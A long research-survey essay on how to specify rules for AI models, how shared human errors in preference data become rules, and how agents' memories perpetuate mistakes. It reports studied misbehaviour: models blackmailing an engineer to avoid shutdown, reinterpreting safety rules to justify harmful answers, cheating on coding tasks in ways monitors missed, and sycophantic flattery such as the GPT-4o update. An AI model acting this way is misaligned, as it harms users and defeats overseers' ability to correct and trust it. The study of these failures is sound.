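The constitution compares clear rules with good judgment. Clear rules are more predictable, and violations are easier to spot. They don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't cover every case, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgment adapts better to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate.

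The argument for explaining rules rests on how training generalizes. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude to "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this doesn't help the person. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude would learn a broader lesson, that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects of this kind. If Claude understands the reason for a rule, it should be less likely to draw the wrong lesson and better able to handle cases the rule's writers didn't foresee.

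The constitution also says that firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Anthropic therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, though it explains those too. By this reasoning, the leaflet company should have a firm rule about safety warnings, because a mistake there can injure someone. It should explain what brevity is for and leave the rest to the assistant's judgment.

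Li and colleagues tested part of this argument. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many detailed subrules. The two longer versions were the same length. With equal amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data, models trained on either longer version were less misaligned than those trained on the rules alone.

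Reasons and subrules differed most clearly in their effect on policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. These results support giving reasons, but they also show that a detailed rulebook works better than a short one. The leaflet company could do both by explaining why warnings matter and listing which parts of a warning must stay.

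### Reasons in the training examples

Reasons can also appear in the examples themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from acting harmfully in invented dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then used context distillation, generating new answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removing the instructions before training. The actions were still correct, but the answers discussed the model's values and ethical reasoning more often. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about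 3%.

The comparison suggests that reasons matter, although the instructions may have improved the answers in other ways too.

Next, the team tried examples much less like the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude responds in line with the constitution. Training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests had cut misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice worked as well, and did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

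In the last and most important step of producing the advice, Claude reread each answer next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The written text clearly helped, even though the trained model never had it in its prompt.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents, and learns how to use them mainly from chats.

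### Whether trained rules survive reinforcement learning

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning after teaching a model its rules, and this may strengthen or weaken the rules' effect. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also promotes.

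OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less encouraging experiment from March 2026. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, a second on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. Afterwards, they scored about the same on average when tested as agents, and the copy trained on bad examples behaved best on some tests. However, the documents were mostly about fictional AIs in particular situations and weren't based on a specification, and OpenAI left out the usual safety training. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on documents that explain a model's own rules.

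In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements carried over to areas the training didn't cover and persisted under adversarial pressure.

The hardest test of trained-in rules is to reward the model for breaking them. Developers can do this by accident, as Cursor did when its rewards led Composer to make broken tool calls. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did it deliberately in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two made it easy to check whether the training had worked, because the original model had neither preference. They combined documents, context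 distillation and reinforcement learning, and the models learned the constitution well.

They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The constitution-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original model. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other requests during the same training slowed the increase but left them at 65%. Putting the constitution back in the prompt afterwards didn't restore their earlier refusals.

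The constitution-trained models had learned their rules well enough to look for loopholes in them. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in only 34% of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary mathematics problem.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat there too. The earlier training still had some effect in other areas. On short writing tasks, these models cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more.

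Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions with and without reasons, and found little difference. This conflicts with the results from Li's team less than it seems to. One constitution gave no reasons, another said only that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived its other rules from America's interests. "Avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust" is a much weaker explanation than a discussion of why the harm matters. The study also used one small model, trained it once on each constitution, and rewarded bad behaviour far more consistently than a developer would by accident. Still, it suggests that giving reasons for a rule won't keep a model following it if training keeps rewarding the model for breaking it.

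### What an auditor can learn from the text

If the leaflet company trains its rules into the assistant, an auditor can still read them to see what the company wanted, which old edits don't show. But the rules don't show whether the training worked. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to Claude's constitution that the model's behaviour may not match the text, and promises that the documents it publishes about each model will report any differences.

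The auditor would also need to know about any training that came later. In the crew experiment, an auditor who had only the Charter couldn't have distinguished the model that usually followed it from the one that usually didn't.

Asking the models would not have helped either, because both knew the Charter's clauses about equally well and were about as likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. A model can therefore learn about the character in a text without fully adopting it.

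An auditor can learn more from the model's reasoning than from its opinions about its rules. If the model often argues that a rule doesn't apply, training may be rewarding it for breaking that rule. But this signal is incomplete. On one of two sets of programming tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

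An auditor can still draw tests from the written rules, as OpenAI does with requests that test its models on particular clauses of its specification. The leaflet company could write test drafts for each of its rules, and SIEVE's method of generating questions from rules could supply many of them. But the company should keep the test cases out of training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to its blackmail test. The model then almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas.

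An auditor may also want to know which rule is responsible for a behaviour. If a company generates its training documents one rule at a time, as Baines and colleagues did, it can at least list the documents that taught each rule. To find out what a rule contributed, it can train a second model without that rule and compare the two. This is expensive, but it can correct a wrong guess about which rule mattered. In the experiment with harmful requests, the constitution slowed the model's decline. The decline was about as slow when Khursheed and colleagues trained a model without the rule against harm, although a reader would probably have credited that rule.

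## How errors that many people share become rules or habits

Collecting more corrections protects a system against mistakes only if people make different mistakes. Suppose 101 reviewers each judge whether a sentence is correct, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least 51 reviewers misjudge the same sentence, which happens about once in 77,000 sentences.

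If the leaflet company instead draws its reviewers from a population in which 70% believe a sentence must not end with a preposition, the majority will judge such a sentence correctly only about once in 77,000 times. Adding reviewers makes this majority even more likely to be wrong, although it makes the first group more reliable.

| Number of reviewers | Majority wrong if each errs independently 30% of the time | Majority wrong if 70% of the population shares the error |
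|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

The reviewers' average accuracy doesn't show whether they share their errors. If reviewers are wrong 30% of the time overall, it could be that 70% of them are wrong on three of every seven questions and none are wrong on the other four. A majority vote among many such reviewers would then be wrong on 43% of questions, which is worse than a typical reviewer.

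People can also err in the same direction without sharing a belief. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators toward answers that offer quick emotional validation. If 20% of judgments come from people under such strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the overall share of validating choices rises by 3 points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

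Shared conditions also make a dataset look more informative than it is. In one example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among such annotators.

### Why common errors pass the filters

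Rule induction methods discard rules that rarely apply, which favours common errors over rare but correct objections. Suppose the company's editors make 1,000 choices between versions of leaflets. In 300 pairs, one version ends a sentence with a preposition and the other uses "in which" instead, and the editors choose "in which" 210 times. In another 20 pairs, one version wrongly says that an acidic limescale remover is safe on marble, and the editors reject that version every time.

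Under ICAI, the preposition rule would get 210 pairs right and 90 wrong, for a net score of 120. The marble rule would get 20 right and none wrong, but it applies to only 2% of the pairs, so ICAI's default cut-off of 10% would remove it. Even without the cut-off, its net score of 20 would rank it far below the preposition rule.

The cut-off has a good purpose: to remove trivial rules like the one about the hot sauce Sahawiq. But counting the pairs a rule applies to can't distinguish trivial rules from ones that are just rarely needed. The refined method, ICAI+, has the same problem. In its last step, Clifford and colleagues add whichever principle most improves a majority vote's match with people's choices, which could favour a rule that covers cases the others miss. But an earlier step drops principles that rarely apply, so the marble rule would probably never reach the last step.

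A team that writes rules by hand can avoid this. The programmers Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe need only one accepted comment to write a rule, so they would keep the marble correction. But they would also keep any mistake that one reviewer made and a colleague accepted.

Rule induction can also turn a tendency into an absolute rule. Suppose 70% of editors choose "in which". An assistant that always writes it matches the editors' choices 70% of the time, while one that writes it in a random 70% of cases matches them only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A method that picks whatever best matches past choices will therefore end up with the absolute rule, even though that rule describes the editors less accurately. If the assistant follows the rule, the 30% who disagreed have no influence on what it writes.

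### The biases that ICAI found

Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to search for unwanted patterns in people's choices. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 choices. The table shows how often people chose the answer that each principle favours, with the share of pairs to which the principle applied in brackets.

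| The principle favours the answer that | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
| is too general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |

The preference for length is weak, but it affects nearly every pair. It isn't clearly an error. An LLM labeled one answer "overly lengthy" in almost every pair, so it may just have picked the longer one, and longer answers often contain more useful information. But a judge that strictly followed the principle of preferring length would choose the longer answer every time, while people chose it only 57% of the time.

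Such principles do get into finished constitutions. In a separate experiment on ordinary human choices, some of ICAI's constitutions included a preference for verbose or redundant answers.

### Whether reading the rules catches the error

Findeis and colleagues warn that if a dataset contains harmful biases, ICAI may write them into a constitution, and whatever people build with that constitution may inherit them. They add that people can at least read and edit a constitution, whereas the biases in a reward model are hidden. They advise users to check every constitution for harmful biases before using it.

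This reply works well for "choose the overly lengthy answer", because few readers would approve a rule with that wording. It works less well for "Do not end a sentence with a preposition", which is short and clear, and which many readers learned at school. If the company asks one of its editors to check the file, there is a 70% chance the editor believes in the rule. If three editors vote, the chance that they approve it rises to 78%.

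The company would do better to investigate a rule whenever anyone objects to it, because a vote discards the objections of anyone who is outvoted. With three editors, the chance that at least one doubts the ban is 66%, and with five it is 83%. This only works if the doubters speak up, and someone would still have to look up the answer.

Vague wording would make the error harder to find. A language model that sees the same choices might instead propose the rule "prefer polished, professional phrasing." Hardly anyone would object to that rule, and nobody could refute it with a usage guide, but a model might still apply it by moving prepositions away from the ends of sentences.

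### How training amplifies a shared preference

Preference training doesn't turn a majority into an absolute rule straight away, but it can come close. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about how any behaviour changes under such training. Let $g$ be 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal trained model described earlier, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales,

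$$\text{share after training} - \text{share before} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is the output's reward, $\beta$ is the optimization pressure, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's outputs. If outputs with the behaviour have a higher $e^{\beta r}$ on average than outputs without it, the covariance is positive and the behaviour becomes more common, whether or not it is good.

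Suppose the assistant starts out using "in which" half the time, and 70% of editors prefer it. If we set the other wording's reward to 0, the reward for "in which" is $\ln(7/3)$. The factor for "in which" is then $(7/3)^\beta$, and the other wording's factor is 1.

- At $\beta = 1$, the factors are 2.33 and 1, so $Z$ is 1.67 and the covariance is 0.33. The share rises by 20 points to 70%, the same as among the editors.
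- At $\beta = 3$, the factors are 12.7 and 1, so $Z$ is 6.85 and the covariance is 2.93. The share rises by 43 points to about 93%.

In its extreme form, this amplification almost eliminates minority preferences from a model's output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51 to 49 split among people is enough to make the ideal model choose the majority's answer every time.

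The researchers propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output. With the right bonus, the ideal model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In tests on two small models, this brought outputs 29% and 41% closer to those predicted preferences than standard training did, by the researchers' own measure. This approach would be fairer to the 30 editors if the choice were a matter of taste, but if the ban is a mistake, the assistant would still follow it 70% of the time.

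### When training rewards agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply their theorem to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. A model becomes more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than answers that correct the user. A few agreeing answers with unusually high rewards can determine which average is higher. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and half correct them. Every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and one in ten has a reward of 3.

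With light training ($\beta = 0.5$), the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 45%. With stronger training ($\beta = 2$), it rises to 85%, and nearly all of that share comes from the charming tenth. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training makes it more honest.

The reward model gets its bias from people's choices, but counting how often people prefer agreement can be misleading. Suppose a model can give one agreeing answer or any of ten corrections. Nine of the corrections are clumsy, and 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer to each of them. The tenth is excellent, and 99% of people prefer it to the agreeing answer. Most people prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs, but a Bradley-Terry reward model gives the corrections a slightly higher average reward than the agreeing answer, because the strong preference for the tenth correction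 outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement.

ICAI would get this case wrong. With 100 choices for each pair, the rule "agree with the user" would be right 541 times and wrong 459 times, so ICAI might keep it. Training makes better use of a strong preference for a rare good answer, while rule induction gives every choice equal weight.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's false belief than to answers that correct it. They added a false belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the reward models scored them. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

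In one experiment, a model wrote several answers to each question, and the answer that the reward model scored highest was kept. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and reduced it on the others. The experiment didn't change any weights, so it tests the direction of the effect but not the full training process. However, a version of the model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

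Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asks a question also judges the answers, because someone who believes something false will tend to prefer answers that agree with that belief. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, it would affect any company that trains on its own users' ratings, since those users wrote the questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

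OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the model more agreeable. It calls this an early assessment and hasn't published tests of each change on its own.

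OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the cause.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.

The company gave more weight to the trial than to the testers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial couldn't have corrected the ratings, because both measured whether users liked the answers. A larger trial would probably have given the same result with more confidence.

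OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but no required test checked whether the new version followed that part of it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

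In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Each user may have sincerely liked being agreed with at the time. The error was to treat that reaction as evidence that the answers were good for them.

### Choices without a settled preference

Some corrections don't reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that annotators often make up a judgment on the spot, read the instructions in different ways, or answer without having a preference. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

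In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words. In 29% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistencies would not cancel out the way random ones mostly would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

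This doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right, since part of the pattern may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent and also raise the average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models. Still, the result shows that a majority verdict can depend heavily on whose answers a company counts.

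People may not notice when someone switches their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not notice the switch in 91% of these cases.

One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Some other participants gave explanations that still matched their original choice, so they may have had a real preference and trusted the page. But the experiment suggests that the reasons people give after a choice can be a poor guide to what caused it.

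Unstable choices can also give a reward model a bias that no annotator had. Wu trained reward models on data after randomly swapping a growing share of the labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a company probably wouldn't notice. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, but the model still scored longer answers higher, and the correlation between length and score was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels. So a trained model's preference for long answers doesn't prove that people wanted them.

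### Telling a shared error from a shared preference

A majority can be right, and a company that overrides it may just be imposing its own taste. Movva and colleagues analyzed preference data with sparse autoencoders and found a case where it matters whether the majority is right. On LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, answers that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than answers that didn't, after adjusting for length. But in HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often.

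The LMArena users weren't necessarily wrong, since many of their votes may have been about harmless requests, where a refusal is annoying. The votes become a problem if a model learns from them that it should never refuse. Movva and colleagues changed the labels only on harmful examples, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its safety score on a standard test rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This result shows that developers can change one part of what a model learns from a crowd's preferences and keep the rest. It doesn't show that refusing harmful requests is right, because the test already counts those refusals as correct.

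Comparing groups of people can reveal which preferences need a closer look. In the ICAI results, Chatbot Arena users tended to reject answers that put neutrality before information, while PRISM participants tended to choose them. When groups differ, the preference probably depends on the people or the setting, so a company shouldn't turn it into a general rule without checking. But agreement between groups proves little if they all learned the same mistake at school.

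Checking for consistency has a similar limit. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking people the same question again at another time, in different words or with the options in a different order. This can expose answers that don't reflect a real preference. But an editor who firmly believes in the ban on final prepositions will give the same answer each time, so these checks won't catch the error.

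Another option is to show people what the system inferred from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. After each choice, participants saw a few statements about what they seemed to prefer, and could confirm, remove or change them. Using these edits could improve predictions of their later choices. This helps when the system has inferred the wrong preference, for example that an editor wants longer sentences. It won't catch the editor's own mistake, because an editor who wants the ban will confirm it.

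To find a mistaken belief, the company has to test for it directly. It could show half of its editors a dictionary's advice on final prepositions and the other half an unrelated page, then ask everyone to choose between the two wordings again. If support for "in which" falls from 70% to 30% only among those who read the advice, most of that support came from a false belief about grammar. If it stays at 70%, most of the editors like the wording, however they came to like it.

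This test works because the ban depends on a claim that people can look up. For safety warnings, the company would need evidence about results, such as whether customers who read the short version still know not to mix the cleaner with bleach. The editors' preferences matter less there, because customers are the ones a mistake would harm. For flattery, the company could ask users weeks later whether the advice had helped them.

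Many preferences involve no factual mistake, so the company has to decide whose taste to follow. If most editors still prefer "in which" after reading the dictionary, the company can reasonably adopt it as house style. It should write the rule as a preference: "In leaflets, we prefer 'in which'. Ending a sentence with a preposition is not an error." That wording gives the assistant no reason to correct a customer's grammar or rewrite a condolence letter.

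## Why a learned error persists and how it can be removed

Suppose the leaflet company adds "Do not end a sentence with a preposition" to its rule file before anyone checks a dictionary. The assistant then writes "in which" in every draft. The 70 editors who believe in the ban are satisfied and leave it alone, and so do the other 30, who don't mind it enough to change it. Before the rule, 70 of the 100 editors changed drafts to this wording. If the company counts unedited text as approved, support for the rule has now risen from 70% to 100%, although no editor has changed their mind.

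The rule has produced evidence for itself, because it shapes what the assistant writes and the company records the result. A model that later draws rules from those records will infer the same ban.

### Lessons that agents write for themselves

An agent can act on a wrong rule, store a record of what it did, and later draw a new rule with the same error from that record, even if someone has deleted the original rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The main experiments on it study agents that write lessons from their own attempts at tasks, without human corrections.

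They compared four kinds of memory:

- Trajectory memory keeps raw records of past attempts, including each action and whether the attempt succeeded.
- Abstraction memory gives the agent rules and strategies that a model has drawn from such records.
- Joint memory gives it both.
- Anti-Persistence keeps only the raw records. For each new task, the agent either uses similar records directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them, which it discards afterwards.

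Three models used each kind of memory in three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed after the last round, averaged over the three environments.

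| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Trajectory | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Abstraction | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Joint | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Anti-Persistence | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Stored rules did worse than raw records in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment. In the other two, both on ALFWorld, they did better by at most about one point. Joint memory also did worse than raw records in seven combinations, but with Gemma it did better in two of the three environments, by 3.3 and 4.6 points. Gemma was the strongest model, so it may have been better at ignoring bad rules.

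On average, every kind of memory was better than none. In the worst case, Llama with joint memory completed 7.2% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 9.4% without memory and 20.0% with raw records alone.

Anti-Persistence also learns from past results which kind of guidance to write, so its lead may not come only from discarding rules. A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. Discarding the guidance raised the success rate in all four settings, most for Llama on ALFWorld (from 26.7% to 54.7%) and least for Qwen on ALFWorld (from 92.7% to 96.0%).

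These results show that keeping rules can do harm, but not that one harmful rule leads to another. To test for that, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that didn't. They then traced which rules were in the agent's prompt when it produced each record. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from records made with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely to be flagged than other rules, by up to 55 percentage points.

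This is weak evidence, because a good rule for hard tasks will also look harmful, and so will the rules descended from it. The researchers don't report how many rules each group contained, and they say the audit shows an association, not a cause.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that survived contrary evidence. The agent in the study rewrote a summary of its progress after every step. The summary kept describing a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. In the summary, the agent also corrected a mistake about its location and later repeated it. The researchers picked this run because it showed the problem, so it doesn't indicate how often such errors occur.

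### Bad luck and lenient grades

An agent can learn a wrong lesson from bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 situations in which an agent regularly does a task, such as sending invoices, with one of two tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool shows that one works 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the latest run, the agent used the better tool, but it failed. This one failure should hardly matter. If the tool had worked in 216 of 240 runs, the failure would lower its success rate from 90.0% to 89.6%.

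A model wrote a lesson from a failed run. A new session of the same model then received the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it received an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run instead. The lesson from the failed run added no evidence about the tools beyond what was already in the prompt.

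Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure can indicate a fault. The lesson's effect fell from 18.1 to 4.2 percentage points when the log included a note that failures were independent. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lessons from lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect.

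Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand cut the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions for successes and failures, and letting the model conclude that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change helped much with Mistral Large 4. A company that writes a rule after every complaint runs a similar risk, so whoever writes its rules should be free to decide that no rule is needed.

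Agents also store wrong answers because they grade themselves too leniently. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 accepted 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. An agent that stores these answers as successes will later use them as examples.

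The researchers built a simple model of how such errors accumulate and measured its parameters on an agent that writes database queries. With no wrong examples in its memory, the agent would get 32% of its tasks wrong. If a share $p$ of its trusted examples are wrong, its error rate is about $e = 0.32 + 0.38p$. It approves 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, so the share of wrong answers among the newly trusted ones is

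$$\frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1-e)}$$

Starting with $p = 0$, this gives a batch that is 28% wrong. If that batch becomes the agent's memory, the agent's error rate rises to 43%, and 39% of the next batch is wrong. The share of wrong entries eventually settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%. Lenient grading without the feedback would have left it at 28%.

### People who accept what the system gives them

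Unlike the feedback in these experiments, human corrections bring in outside information. An editor can reject a draft for a reason the system has never recorded, while an agent that grades its own work may never discover its mistake. A wrong rule that annoys editors should therefore not last long, but one they believe in or barely notice could last as long as an agent's own mistakes. None of these experiments tracked rules drawn from human corrections over many rounds, so this comparison is inferred from evidence about parts of the loop.

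People do adopt a system's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations on topics such as vaccine decisions. Those who saw labels suggested by an LLM worked no faster than the others, but felt more confident. They accepted so many of the suggestions that the distribution of labels changed significantly.

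When the researchers used these labels to grade the LLM, its score rose. Many excerpts had several defensible labels, so people weren't necessarily accepting errors. But an LLM's score means less if the people who chose the correct answers saw its suggestions first. The leaflet company would have this problem if it judged its assistant by how much of each draft the editors kept.

People and an AI system can also treat each other's opinions as independent evidence when they aren't. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group in which each person makes their own observations and consults an AI system that learns from everyone's opinions. Because the system's answer partly reflects what people already told it, those who consult it count their own evidence twice and become more confident. The system then learns from their more confident opinions.

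Let $n$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight the system gives each person's opinion, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the system's. In the model, the group reaches the truth if

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

Multiply the number of people by the weight the assistant gives each person and by the weight each person gives the assistant, $\lambda_2$. If the product is above 1, early random errors grow faster than new observations can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 editors, two weights just above 0.1 would be enough. This assumes that the weight the assistant gives each person doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the assistant gave each of the 100 editors a weight of 0.01, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and the group would go wrong only if editors trusted the assistant more than themselves.

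The model also assumes that people's own observations are right on average, which isn't true of a shared error.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations with GPT models. After some new versions came out, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as the theory predicts. In other cases the variety increased, perhaps because people found new uses for the models.

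### Deleting a rule from text

Deleting the ban from the rule file takes effect with the next draft. But by then the company may have a checklist and a style summary based on the ban, as well as hundreds of leaflets written under it. Any of these could bring the ban back.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested how much information survives when a system deletes only the original record. They gave an agent a secret code, copied it into a summary, and deleted the original message. A small Qwen model revealed the code in about two thirds of cases, and never did so when it hadn't received the code. In a separate test, three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases when the memory contained only its parts and a rule for combining them. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted message stopped the leak.

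The problem also affects memory systems that developers use. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. The paper's method first withdraws everything that depends on the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material. This leaves no affected item in use, but only if the system has a complete record of which items came from which sources.

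Withdrawing so much also removes useful material. After deletions, the method restored only 22.4% of the candidates for rebuilding in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other.

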